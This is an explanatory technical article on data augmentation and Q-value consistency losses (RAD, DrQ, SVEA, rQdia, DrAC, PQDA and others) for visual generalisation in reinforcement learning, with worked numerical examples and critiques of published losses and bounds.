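# Q-consistency regularisation and auxiliary objectives for generalisation in visual reinforcement learning

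## What problem do these methods address, and what does invariance mean?

Visual reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a simulated robot, chooses actions based on camera images and learns by trial and error which ones bring more numerical reward. An agent that has mastered a task can fail at it when the background wall changes colour. Visual generalisation is the ability to keep performing well when the scene looks different but the task is the same. One family of training methods aims for this by training the agent to produce matching outputs or internal features for altered copies of the same image.

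Hansen and Wang (2020) show this failure in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, where they trained a simulated robot arm to push a yellow cube onto a red disc. An episode lasted 50 steps, and the arm earned 1 point for each step with the cube on the disc, minus a small penalty that grew with the cube's distance from the disc. A standard agent averaged 14.5 points in its training scene and 7.2 in scenes with random colours. In scenes with video backgrounds it averaged 0.9, which means it had more or less stopped doing the task. The five runs differed widely, and the tests also varied the camera, lighting and textures, so the background may not account for the whole drop.

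The training scenes are part of the explanation. The DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk, uses a fixed camera view, constant lighting and one static background. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The Distracting Control Suite* that every change in these images goes with a change in something that matters for the task, so an agent trained on them has no reason to learn to ignore anything. Hansen and Wang found that their comparison agents tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in the training scene but be missing elsewhere. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) still describe substantial losses in performance from minor shifts in background, lighting or camera position in *VIGOR*.

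### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each time step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to the next state s′. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

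A single image rarely shows the whole state. For example, one frame of a swinging pole shows its angle but not its speed. Most methods therefore stack a few consecutive frames, often three, and treat the stack as the state. Below, s denotes such a stack.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could act perfectly by always taking the action with the highest one, which is called the greedy action. Q-learning estimates these values with a neural network, the critic. It trains the critic towards a number called the Q-target:

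y = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q̄(s′, a′)

The training loss is the squared difference (Q(s, a) − y)². If the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10, and γ is 0.99, the Q-target y is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the critic currently outputs 8, minimising the loss raises that output towards 10.9. The critic learns partly from its own estimates, so an error in one state's estimated value can spread to the estimates for states that lead to it.

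The bar in Q̄ marks a target network, a copy of the critic that changes slowly. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) gives the usual update, in which the copy's parameters after each step become (1 − ζ) times their old value plus ζ times the critic's, where ζ is small, for instance 0.01. Without the copy, every update to the critic would also change the target it is trained to match. Training draws random batches of transitions (s, a, r, s′) from a replay buffer, a store of past experience.

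When actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, searching all of them for the highest Q-value is impractical. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the actor, which learns to output actions to which the critic assigns high values. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which many of the methods discussed here build on, also rewards the actor for keeping its actions somewhat random.

The critic and actor usually share an encoder f, a network that turns the stack of frames into a feature vector z = f(s). Smaller networks called heads turn z into Q-values or actions. In Stone and colleagues' set-up, only the critic's loss trained SAC's encoder, and the actor used the resulting features. Any change to the critic's training that improves or damages the encoder therefore also affects the agent's behaviour.

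### What changes at test time

*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a family of environments that have the same states, actions, dynamics and rewards and differ only in the observation function, the rule that turns a state into an image. It defines a policy's visual generalisation gap as the absolute difference between its expected return under the training images and under the test images. The gap has to be read alongside the return itself, because a policy that fails equally under both sets of images has a gap of zero.

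The usual test is zero-shot, meaning the agent trains in one scene and is then tested in changed scenes without further learning. Four test suites are common in this literature, and they differ considerably in what they change.

Hansen and Wang introduced DMControl-GB, which takes tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and has four test sets. Two randomise the colours of the background, floor and agent. The other two add natural video, which replaces only the sky in the easy version and everything behind the agent in the hard version.

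The Distracting Control Suite uses the same tasks but varies object colours, background videos and camera pose. The strength of each variation is adjustable, and each can stay fixed for an episode or change during it. Stone and colleagues found that the best agents trained without distractions lost half their score when an unfamiliar background made up less than a tenth of the blended background.

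*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers locomotion, table-top manipulation, dexterous hands, indoor navigation and driving. It varies appearance, lighting, camera view, scene structure and the robot's body.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take a written instruction along with camera images. It varies the camera viewpoint, lighting, background textures, sensor noise, object layout, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instruction.

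The last two suites include changes outside the formal problem. A different robot arm changes the dynamics as well as the image, and a target object in a new place requires a different movement. Enforcing agreement between two views of the old situation cannot teach the agent the new action. By the counts in *DIVA* (2026), 5,418 of the 10,030 test variants in LIBERO-Plus fall under the four factors that alter only the image. A total score on such a suite therefore combines invariance with other skills. For example, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success overall and 60.9% under camera changes.

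### The common augmentations

An augmentation is a random transformation t applied to an image s during training, and the result t(s) is another view of the same moment. Seven augmentations appear repeatedly.

- Random shift moves the image by a few pixels. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, pad an 84 × 84 image by 4 pixels on each side, repeating the border, and cut a random 84 × 84 window out of it.
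- Random crop cuts a smaller window from a larger picture, for example 84 × 84 pixels from 100 × 100.
- Random convolution passes the image through a network layer with random weights, which changes colours and textures and leaves shapes largely intact.
- Random overlay blends the image with an unrelated photograph ε, as (1 − α)s + αε, where Hansen and Wang set α to 0.5.
- Colour jitter adds random noise to the hue, saturation and brightness of the image.
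- Cutout covers a small random patch with black.
- Rotation turns the image, in the version of Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

Laskin and colleagues augment every frame in a stack with the same random parameters. If each frame were shifted differently, a stationary robot would appear to move, and the stack would no longer show the robot's true speed.

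Researchers call shift and crop weak augmentations, and random convolution and overlay strong ones. According to Hansen and Wang, weak augmentations may help an agent learn from less experience but do little for generalisation, while strong ones help generalisation but slow learning. The line between "augmented" and "clean" varies between papers. Hansen and Wang crop every image by default and call the cropped images non-augmented, so their clean images have already been weakly augmented.

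### Three kinds of invariance

"Invariant" can describe the features, the Q-values or the policy, and these are different properties. Let T be the set of augmentations in use. For all states s, all actions a and all t in T:

Feature invariance: f(t(s)) = f(s)

Q-invariance: Q(t(s), a) = Q(s, a)

Policy invariance: π(a | t(s)) = π(a | s)

The second and third definitions follow Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

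Feature invariance is the strongest of the three, provided that the heads see the image only through the features. Write the critic as Q(s, a) = q(f(s), a), where q is the critic's head. If f(t(s)) = f(s), then

Q(t(s), a) = q(f(t(s)), a) = q(f(s), a) = Q(s, a),

which is Q-invariance. The same substitution in the actor's head gives policy invariance. The proviso matters in practice, because an actor with an encoder of its own gets no guarantee from invariance in the critic's encoder.

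Under Q-invariance, every action has the same value on both views, so the greedy action is also the same if ties are broken consistently. A separately trained actor only approximates the greedy action, so its output may still change with the background even when the critic's does not.

Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, an encoder might output two features, the robot's position and the brightness of the background, and a critic head might give brightness a weight of zero. The Q-values are then the same on all views that differ only in brightness, so the critic is Q-invariant even though the features differ. An actor head on the same encoder can still use the brightness.

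Policy invariance also does not imply Q-invariance. Suppose a critic gives two actions the values (5, 3) on one view and (9, 4) on another. The greedy policy is the same on both views because the first action has the higher value each time, but the critic is not Q-invariant because the values differ. A SAC-style policy would also differ between the views, since SAC aims to choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where the temperature α sets how random the policy is. At α = 1, the first action would have a probability of about 88% on the first view and 99% on the second. If the second pair of values were (9, 7), the probability would be about 88% on both views, so the SAC-style policy would be invariant even though the critic would not be.

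If a policy behaves identically on every view of the same state, it earns the same return on each, so its true Q-values must agree across views, as Hu and colleagues note. But a critic only estimates those values. It can assign the same situation a value of 5 in front of a grey wall and 9 in front of a blue one, and training on Q-targets can pass that error on to other states.

Trained networks reach these equalities only approximately, and the approximate versions need extra conditions. Suppose two views have features a distance d apart, and the critic head's output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Their Q-values can then differ by up to L · d, so if L is large, a small difference in features can produce a large difference in value. Whether an error in the Q-values changes the greedy action depends on the margin between the best action and the runner-up. If their values are 5 and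 3, an error smaller than 1 in each cannot change the greedy action, but if the margin is only 0.1, an error of 0.06 in each can.

### The assumption underneath

So far the equations describe networks. Whether a network ought to satisfy them depends on the task. Kostrikov and colleagues define an optimality-invariant transformation as one that preserves the Q-values:

Q(s, a) = Q(t(s), a) for all states s, actions a and transformations t in T

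Optimality invariance looks identical to Q-invariance, but here Q means the true value of an action in the task, rather than a critic's output. A training loss can make a critic Q-invariant, but training cannot change whether optimality invariance holds, because that depends on the task and the set of augmentations.

The theory of state abstraction, which studies when an agent may treat different states as one, shows why the condition matters. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) calls an abstraction "Q*-irrelevant" if two states share the same features only when their optimal Q-values agree for every action. Q-learning on such features still converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink suitably. Merging states that agree only on the best action does not always preserve the optimal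 policy, according to a result that *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates. These theorems do not cover deep networks, whose training has no comparable guarantee, but they identify which merges are safe in principle. An encoder that gives s and t(s) the same features makes a safe merge if t is optimality-invariant.

Papers differ in how much invariance they assume. Hu and colleagues assume only that transformations leave the optimal policy unchanged, which is weaker than assuming that they leave every Q-value unchanged. If the true values were (5, 3) in one image and (9, 4) in its altered copy, the weaker assumption would hold and the stronger one would fail, and a loss that forced the Q-values together would train the critic towards a wrong value. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*,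 argue that strong augmentations break optimality invariance, and that designers justify them by prior knowledge of what will vary at test time. Hansen and colleagues nevertheless apply the definition to strong augmentations as well. Ma and colleagues seem closer to the truth for overlay, since a photograph blended in at half strength can hide a thin limb, and an image without the limb no longer determines the state, so the Q-values are at best approximately equal.

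The augmentations must also cover the changes that will occur at test time. Hansen and colleagues expect better generalisation when the set of augmentations is large enough to overlap with those changes. A set that contains only tiny shifts may leave the task unchanged but teach the agent nothing about video backgrounds. A larger set is more likely to overlap with the test-time changes, but it is also more likely to include a transformation that alters the task.

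Rotating an image can make it inconsistent with the stored action and reward. *rQdia* (2025) considers an agent that earns reward for moving right. Rotating the image by 180 degrees makes this motion appear leftward, but the stored action and reward stay the same. Ma and colleagues warn that rotating or flipping an image may produce errors unless the action changes to match. Colour jitter carries a similar risk when the agent needs colour to identify which object to pick up.

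The training data cannot reveal such a mistake. The replay buffer holds only transitions that the environment produced in the training scene. When a method augments an image, it pairs the new image with the action and reward from the original transition. The agent never encountered the new image in the environment, so the buffer has no record of what would have followed from it. A critic can therefore fit every augmented example closely even if the assumption behind those examples is false. Support for the assumption has to come from knowledge of how the task works or from trials in scenes where the appearance has actually changed.

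## How do losses tie Q-values across augmented views?

Most methods feed augmented images into the usual critic loss, (Q(s, a) − y)², and some add a second term. When an actor chooses the actions, the Q-target for a stored transition (s, a, r, s′) is

y = r + γ · Q̄(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π(· | s′)

The formulas here leave out the bonus for random behaviour that SAC adds to y. Training applies a stop-gradient, written sg[·], to y. The value of y enters the loss, but the update treats it as a constant, even though changing the network would also change y.

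Most of the losses below date from 2020 to 2024, and newer methods use them as components or baselines. The losses differ in which quantities they make equal, which actions they apply to, and where they place a stop-gradient.

### Training on augmented images

RAD, the method of Laskin and colleagues, replaces the original images with augmented ones and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone. In the general form that Hu and colleagues give, its critic loss is

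L_RAD = (Q(t(s), a) − y(t′(s′)))²

Here t and t′ are random augmentations, and y(t′(s′)) is the Q-target computed from the augmented next image. It is a constant, as before.

This loss ties together the Q-values of different views of a state, even though it never compares two views directly. Training draws the same transition from the replay buffer many times and alters it differently each time. If the transformations t of the current state and t′ of the next state are independent, the targets for every view of s come from the same distribution, and the expected loss is lowest when Q(t(s), a) equals the average target for every t. If a single transformation altered both images, the constraint would be weaker. The critic could then fit separate values for views with blue walls and views with grey walls, and only the shared rewards would keep those values similar.

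The tie covers the stored action a and no other, since the buffer holds no reward for actions the agent did not take.

Kostrikov and colleagues extended this idea in DrQ, short for data-regularized Q. DrQ averages the Q-target over K views of the next state and the loss over M views of the current one:

y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q̄(t′ₖ(s′), a′ₖ), with a′ₖ drawn from π(· | t′ₖ(s′))

L_DrQ = (1/M) Σₘ (Q(tₘ(s), a) − y)²

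A larger K makes the target less noisy. A larger M makes the critic fit the same target on several views in a single update. Kostrikov and colleagues set both to 2 for continuous control and to 1 for Atari games. For continuous control they used only random shifts of up to 4 pixels, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 possible shifts. With K = M = 1, DrQ differs from RAD only in the choice of augmentation and other settings.

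DrQ has no separate term for agreement between views, but a line of algebra shows that it contains one. Write qₘ for the Q-value on view m and q̄ for the mean of the M values. Then

(1/M) Σₘ (qₘ − y)² = (q̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σₘ (qₘ − q̄)²

The first part of the loss fits the average Q-value to the target. The second is the variance of the Q-values across views, so it acts as a Q-consistency loss. For two views, it equals a quarter of the squared difference between their Q-values. Hu and colleagues derive a similar result for a linear critic, whose expected loss is the squared error on the average image plus the variance that the transformations cause in its output. A method can therefore enforce consistency without an explicit consistency term, but it then has no separate setting for how strongly to enforce it.

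### Two streams with one clean target

In RAD and DrQ, the augmentation also affects the Q-target. Small shifts do little harm there, but strong augmentations can make training unstable. Hansen and colleagues designed SVEA to avoid this by keeping strong augmentations out of the target:

L_SVEA = w₁ (Q(s, a) − y)² + w₂ (Q(t(s), a) − y)²

The target y comes from the clean next image. "Clean" images have a small random shift, and t adds a strong augmentation such as random convolution or overlay. Both terms use the same y, so the loss pulls the clean and augmented values towards one number, again only for the stored action. Because y is a constant, the strongly augmented image can affect later targets only by changing the critic's weights, which the target network slowly copies.

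When w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, SVEA's loss is, by the algebra above, the squared error of the average of the two Q-values plus a quarter of the squared difference between them.

### Penalising the gap itself

The other approach is to compare the two views directly. *rQdia* adds this term to the critic loss:

L_rQdia = (1/n) Σᵢ (Q(s, aᵢ) − Q(t(s), aᵢ))²

The actions a₁ to aₙ are all the actions in the current mini-batch, including those the agent took in other states. In games with a short list of possible actions, the sum covers all of them. The loss as printed has no stop-gradient, so training on it changes the Q-values for both views.

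The extra actions matter because one action's Q-value can match across views while the greedy action differs. Suppose the critic assigns two actions the values (5, 3) on the clean image and (5, 8) on the augmented one. If the stored action is the first, a loss on that action alone is zero, even though the greedy action changes from the first to the second. The *rQdia* loss would penalise the difference between 3 and 8.

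Comparing more actions takes more computation. With a mini-batch of 512 transitions, the size that Kostrikov and colleagues used, pairing every state with every action gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs for each of the two views. The encoder still processes each image only once, and *rQdia* allows using a subset of the actions. A harder problem is that the buffer rarely contains evidence of how well an action taken in one state would have worked in another, so the loss can make two Q-value estimates agree without making either accurate.

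*rQdia* reports that the term improved DrQ in 9 of 12 comparisons, across six tasks at two training lengths. The term lowered the score on a task where a finger spins an object, and the paper does not establish why. These comparisons measure learning in the training scene, so they are weak evidence about performance in unseen scenes.

Hu and colleagues write an explicit gap differently, with a stop-gradient on the clean value:

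L_gap = (Q(s, a) − y)² + λ (Q(t(s), a) − sg[Q(s, a)])²

The second term, weighted by λ, applies only to the stored action. It moves the Q-value of the augmented view towards that of the clean view, but not the reverse.

### One transition, worked through

Suppose the critic outputs 10 for the clean image and 6 for the augmented image, and the Q-target is 12. The table gives each loss and its derivative with respect to each output. Gradient descent moves an output against its derivative, so an output with a negative derivative rises.

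| Loss | Size | Derivative, clean value | Derivative, augmented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image only | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Augmented image only | 36 | 0 | −12 |
| SVEA, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 20 | −2 | −6 |
| Gap with stop-gradient, λ = 1 | 20 | −4 | −8 |
| Gap without stop-gradient, λ = 1 | 20 | +4 | −8 |

Three of the losses equal 20 but have different effects. SVEA pulls both values towards 12. The gap loss with a stop-gradient pulls the clean value towards 12 and the augmented value towards the clean value, which is currently 10. The augmented value will eventually reach 12, but only because the clean value moves there.

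Without the stop-gradient, the clean value at first moves away from its target. The ordinary critic loss contributes −4 to its derivative, and the gap term contributes 2 × (10 − 6) = +8, for a total of +4. With a step size of 0.1, the clean value falls from 10 to 9.6 and then to 9.52 before it starts to climb. Both values still end at 12, where the loss is zero, so the stop-gradient changes only the path they take. In general, a clean value below its target moves away from it whenever λ times its lead over the augmented value exceeds its distance from the target. Here that product is 4 and the distance is 2. At λ = 0.5 they would be equal, and the first step would leave the clean value unchanged.

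The argument for holding the clean image's output constant is that it is usually more accurate than the augmented image's output. *Focus On What Matters* (2024) applies this reasoning to a related loss, which trains a network to find the task-relevant parts of an altered image. The loss uses the network's output on the original image as its reference, with a stop-gradient, because that output converges to an accurate value more easily. The paper also adds a Q-value consistency loss because Q-values on transformed images vary widely.

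A real critic computes both Q-values from the same weights, so an update that raises the augmented view's value also shifts the clean view's, even with a stop-gradient. This effect is missing from the table, where the two values are independent.

### When an explicit term is only a sampling choice

The gap loss pulls the augmented value towards the clean value. Hu and colleagues also consider pulling it towards the Q-target instead:

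L_E = (Q(s, a) − y)² + λ · E[(Q(t(s), a) − y)²]

E[·] is the average over random augmentations t. They call this explicit regularisation because a separate term handles the augmented views. Training directly on augmented images, as RAD and DrQ do, is implicit regularisation. They show that L_E is the same as implicit regularisation with a larger share of clean images.

Dividing L_E by 1 + λ gives a weighted average of squared errors, all measured against the same target y. The clean image has weight 1/(1 + λ), and the augmented images share the remaining λ/(1 + λ). Training on randomly chosen views gives the same average if the clean image is chosen with probability 1/(1 + λ) and the Q-target always uses the clean next image. If the augmentations sometimes leave the image unchanged, those draws also count towards the clean share. The factor 1 + λ rescales the loss, which a change in the learning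 rate can offset.

With λ = 1, half the draws are clean, so the explicit loss is the same as SVEA's with equal weights, up to scale. In the worked transition, L_E is 4 + 36 = 40, twice SVEA's 20. With λ = 3, a quarter of the draws would be clean.

The equivalence holds only for the average loss. A method that evaluates both terms at every update has less random variation than one that draws a single view each time. The equivalence also fails for the gap loss, because its second term pulls towards the critic's current clean output instead of y, and changing the sampling probabilities can't change the target.

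Hu and colleagues prefer y as the reference because, they argue, it has a smaller bias. The error in y comes from the next state's estimated value, which is multiplied by γ, so the squared error in y is γ² times that of the estimate. At γ = 0.99 this reduces the squared error by only about 2%, though averaging over possible next actions can reduce it further. The argument also assumes that the critic is as accurate for the actions the current policy would take next as for the stored actions it trains on, which seems optimistic. They acknowledge that a single sampled y varies more than the average in the derivation. A better reason to use y may be that, as in the worked transition, the augmented value learns from the reward directly instead of only after the clean value has learned from it.

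### Penalising the slope

All the losses so far compare separate views. Tangent prop, which Simard and colleagues proposed for computer vision in 1991, penalises how fast the output changes as the transformation gets stronger. Hu and colleagues adapted it to the critic. If τ is the parameter of the transformation, such as the distance of a shift, the penalty is

L_tp = |∂Q(t_τ(s), a) / ∂τ|²

By the chain rule, the derivative of the Q-value with respect to τ is the critic's sensitivity to each pixel times the rate at which that pixel changes with τ, summed over all pixels. Hu and colleagues approximate the change in the image by transforming it with two slightly different values of τ and dividing the difference between the results by the difference in τ. For overlay, τ could be the blending weight. Increasing τ would then blend more of the photograph into the camera frame, and the penalty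 would discourage changes in the Q-value as this happens.

Penalising the slope of the Q-value with respect to the transformation's parameter makes the Q-values of neighbouring views nearly equal for the stored action. This extends to distant views only if the slope stays small all the way between them. If the slope never exceeds c, two views whose parameters differ by d have Q-values that differ by at most c · d. A critic's Q-values could be flat around the untransformed image and change sharply further out. The original version of the loss measured the slope only at the untransformed image, and Hu and colleagues extended it to transformed images.

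The penalty uses no clean reference value and no stop-gradient. It doesn't determine what the Q-value should be, since a critic that outputs zero everywhere has no slope, so it must be combined with the ordinary critic loss. The slope must also be squared, because otherwise training could lower the loss indefinitely by making the slope more and more negative. The main formula in Hu and colleagues omits the square, although their restatement of the original method includes it.

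Augmentation alone already ties Q-values across views to some extent. For a non-linear critic, Hu and colleagues cite an upper bound on the expected loss over augmented images. The bound is the loss on the average image plus a penalty on the critic's slope in the directions the augmentations move the image. Tangent prop adds this penalty to the loss explicitly. On a task where a two-legged figure runs, adding tangent prop to their other changes lowered the standard deviation of the critic loss across shifts from 0.319 to 0.280. Earlier runs differed from one another by about as much, so this result alone is weak evidence.

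### Making the policy agree as well

A method can also act on the policy directly. DrAC, which Raileanu and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this with one term for the value and one for the policy. It builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that learns V(s), the value of a state under the current policy, instead of a value for each action. In the notation used here, the terms that Hu and colleagues restate are

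G_V = (V̂(s) − V(t(s)))²

G_π = KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | t(s)))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Hu and colleagues describe V̂(s), the reference for the value, once as the sum of rewards the agent collected after s and once as the critic's output on the clean image under a stop-gradient. It is a constant under both descriptions, but only the observed rewards add new information about the task.

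The value term alone doesn't ensure that the agent acts the same way in both views, because V is a single number per state. Two views can both have a value of 5 but lead to different actions. The policy term covers every action because it compares whole distributions. In their own general version of this loss, Hu and colleagues put a stop-gradient on π(· | s), so that the term updates only the policy on the augmented view.

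RAD and DrQ have no such policy term. They train the actor on augmented images, and whether that makes the policy invariant depends on the critic. SAC's actor loss on an augmented view is

α log π(â | t(s)) − Q(t(s), â), with â drawn from π(· | t(s))

Its expected value is lowest when the policy on that view equals

g(a | t(s)) = exp(Q(t(s), a)/α) / Z(t(s))

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The critic's values on each view therefore set the policy that the actor learns there. If the critic is Q-invariant, g is the same for every view, and training moves the policy on all views towards one distribution. If the critic is not invariant, the actor can learn its disagreements. In the earlier example, with values (5, 3) on one view and (9, 4) on another, the actor loss could reach its minimum on both views with a policy that still differed between them. Full invariance is not strictly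 necessary, because Z cancels any difference between views that is the same for all actions.

Hu and colleagues show that once the critic is invariant, the actor loss contains a hidden policy-consistency term, KL(π(· | t(s)) ‖ sg[π(· | s)]), which has the two policies in the opposite order from the explicit term. Because of this order, part of the hidden term rewards the augmented policy for being more random. The corresponding part of the explicit term depends only on the clean policy, which is held constant, so it doesn't affect training. They found training less stable with the hidden term and recommend adding the explicit one.

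On the same running task with random shifts, the average divergence between DrQ's policies on two shifted views was 0.293. Adding a KL term with a fixed reference lowered it to 0.135, and using the policy on another randomly shifted view as the reference lowered it to 0.099. The drop is large compared with the variation between runs, so the KL term appears to make the policy more consistent across views. This does not show that the policy is good, because it can choose the same poor action on both views.

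### What the theory adds

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *What Effects the Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, connect agreement of this kind to performance in new scenes. They bound the shortfall d(π*, π_θ) between the expected return of an expert policy π* and that of the learned policy π_θ:

d(π*, π_θ) ≤ 2T √(C · ε)

T is the length of an episode. C limits how much more often a policy reaches any state-action pair than the expert does. ε is the average squared difference, over the situations the expert meets, between the learned policy's values and targets computed from the expert's values. Wang and colleagues conclude that a method should keep behaviour similar across scenes, which relates to C, and make the critic accurate, which relates to ε.

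The bound is hard to use numerically. Since the physics is the same in every scene, the ratio behind C is a product of ratios of action probabilities, one per step. If the learned policy were only 1% more likely than the expert to take the chosen action at each of 500 steps, the product would be about 145. Wang and colleagues also define C as a limit that holds for every policy in the class under consideration, so training one policy within that class does not formally change C. The theorem is better read as a motivation for consistency losses than as a guarantee for any of them.

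A second step is also informal. Wang and colleagues consider it difficult to make action distributions agree across scenes directly, so they use agreement in values instead, and they interpret the losses of DrQ and SVEA as ways of reducing ε. This is reasonable for those two methods, because their losses train the Q-values for both views towards a Q-target that contains the reward. It would not hold for a loss that only penalised the gap between views, because a critic that outputs zero for everything has no gap and can still have a large ε.

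The method they derive from this, truncated return prediction, has the same two-stream form as SVEA:

L_TRP = 0.5 (F(s, a₀, …, a_H) − R_H)² + 0.5 (F(t(s), a₀, …, a_H) − R_H)²

F is a separate network that takes one observation and the sequence of actions recorded from that moment on, and predicts R_H, the discounted reward the agent collected over those steps. The loss pulls F's predictions on the clean and augmented views towards the same R_H, given the same actions. R_H is recorded data, so no stop-gradient is necessary. The loss trains the encoder that the critic uses, but not the critic's head.

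### Which actions should the loss compare?

The replay buffer contains actions from many earlier versions of the policy. Wang and colleagues consider this useful, because enforcing agreement across views for many policies should leave fewer ways for behaviour to shift in a new scene. To support this, they compared SVEA with a variant whose critic learned from an expert policy throughout training, and ordinary SVEA scored higher on every task. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of varied actions, because the variant also changed what the critic was learning. A critic trained on an expert's values may be a poor guide for an actor that cannot yet behave like the expert.

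Zhou, Wu and Tan (2026) take the opposite view in *PQDA*. They argue that stored actions make the consistency loss biased and unstable, because the current policy would no longer choose them. They want to replace the plain squared gap, (Q(s, a) − Q(t(s), a))², where a is a stored action. They also attribute this approach to DrQ and SVEA, although neither contains the gap as a separate term.

"Bias" seems too strong a word for the problem, because Q-invariance is a condition on every action. If the augmentation preserves Q-values, the two views should agree on any action, old or new. The choice of actions determines where training enforces the condition. Enforcing it at the current policy's actions still makes sense, since the actor's loss and the Q-targets both evaluate the critic there.

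The printed loss in *PQDA* does something else. It is

L_PAQC = (Q(s, a) − Q(t(s), a′))², with a′ = μ(t(s))

Here a is still the stored action, and a′ is the mean of the current policy's action distribution on the augmented view, so the two Q-values are computed from different images and different actions. Suppose the critic is perfectly invariant to augmentation, the stored action is worth 5 and the current policy's action is worth 8. The loss is then (5 − 8)² = 9, even though augmentation changes neither value. Reducing the loss means raising the value of the worse action or lowering that of the better one, which works against the purpose of a critic. The ordinary critic loss would counteract this, and the problem would shrink as the stored actions became more like the current policy's.

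The theorem that accompanies the loss has a related gap. It assumes that Q changes by at most L_Q per unit of change in state or action, and that the policy's action changes by at most L_π per unit of change in state. With ε_aug as the size of the change that the augmentation makes, the printed bound is

|Q(s, a) − Q(t(s), a′)| ≤ L_Q (1 + L_π) · ε_aug

The printed bound follows if a is μ(s), the current policy's action on the clean image, because the two actions then differ by at most L_π · ε_aug. If a is a stored action, the bound needs another term, L_Q · ‖a − μ(s)‖, to account for the distance between the stored action and the current one. Without this term, the bound fails even when the augmentation leaves the image unchanged, because ε_aug is then zero and the bound would require the stored and current actions to have exactly the same Q-value.

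Even with a = μ(s), the bound does not support Zhou and colleagues' claim that their loss usually gives a tighter limit than the standard one. Under the same assumptions, the Q-values of two views at the same action differ by at most L_Q · ε_aug, which is smaller than that bound.

Either of two small changes to the formula would remove the problem. The loss could compare Q(s, a′) with Q(t(s), a′), using the current policy's action on both views, and would then be zero for an invariant critic. Or it could compare Q(s, μ(s)) with Q(t(s), μ(t(s))), and would then be zero if the critic and the policy were both invariant. The second version matches the theorem. Zhou and colleagues may have implemented one of these, since they describe the method as taking its actions from the current policy. Their diagram also marks a stop-gradient that is missing from the printed equation, but it is unclear which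 of the two values the stop-gradient applies to.

The article refers readers to an appendix for the proof, but the proceedings version does not contain that appendix, and its proceedings page lists neither a supplement nor code. Zhou and colleagues report that average scores across three methods were 3% to 9% better with their term than with the plain gap. This is some evidence for the loss their program computed, but without the code, readers cannot tell whether that was the printed loss.

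## Why can augmentation destabilise value learning, and which networks should see it?

Strongly altering the next image s′ can make the Q-target wrong. Strongly altering the current image s can make it so hard to interpret that the critic fits even a correct target poorly. Hansen and colleagues described both problems in 2021.

### How an error spreads from the Q-target

Suppose a transition has a reward of 1, γ is 0.99 and the next state is worth 10, so the correct target is 10.9. The critic values the clean next image correctly but has not learned to ignore random convolution. It outputs 6 for half of the recoloured copies and 14 for the other half, so the target is either 6.94 or 14.86, depending on which copy is sampled. These targets average 10.9, but each update moves the critic towards one that is off by about 4.

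Now suppose the critic outputs 6 on half the copies and 8 on the other half. The targets are 6.94 and 8.92. They vary less than before, but their average is 7.93, about 3 points too low. Averaging over more copies would remove the variance in the first example but not the bias in the second.

In either case the critic learns from the faulty target, and the target network slowly copies the critic. At ζ = 0.01, the target network absorbs about 63% of a lasting change in the critic's weights within 100 updates. The error then enters the targets of every state that leads to s. It shrinks by 1% per step, so about 90% of it remains ten steps earlier. The rewards stored with those earlier transitions are correct, but adding them to a faulty value does not remove its error.

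Variance can also bias the Q-target when it takes a maximum over actions. If two actions are both worth 10 and the critic independently outputs 6 or 14 for each with equal probability, the higher output is 14 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 12 instead of 10. Actor-critic methods avoid this maximum, but Hansen and colleagues point out that these methods add another source of error because the actor chooses the next action a′ from the altered image. If the alteration leads the actor to choose a poor action, the target reflects a mistake the agent might never make on a clean image.

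Even without augmentation, Q-learning's value estimates can diverge because it combines a neural network, training on its own estimates, and data from older policies. This combination is known as the "deadly triad". A target network makes training steadier, but randomly altering the next image undoes some of that effect.

### When altered images dominate the gradient

Hansen and colleagues call the second problem over-regularisation. Augmentation is a regulariser, meaning that it stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. But in reinforcement learning, even fitting the training scene is difficult. If the critic cannot fit the altered images well, their large errors dominate the gradient, and the value estimates for clean images become less accurate because both depend on the same weights.

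In the previous section's example transition, the augmented image's derivative under SVEA's equal weights was three times as large as the clean image's. If every image in the batch is augmented, there are no clean images to counteract the augmented derivatives.

Using a clean next image does not fully solve this problem. If training on altered images has distorted the critic's values for clean images, the targets will be distorted too.

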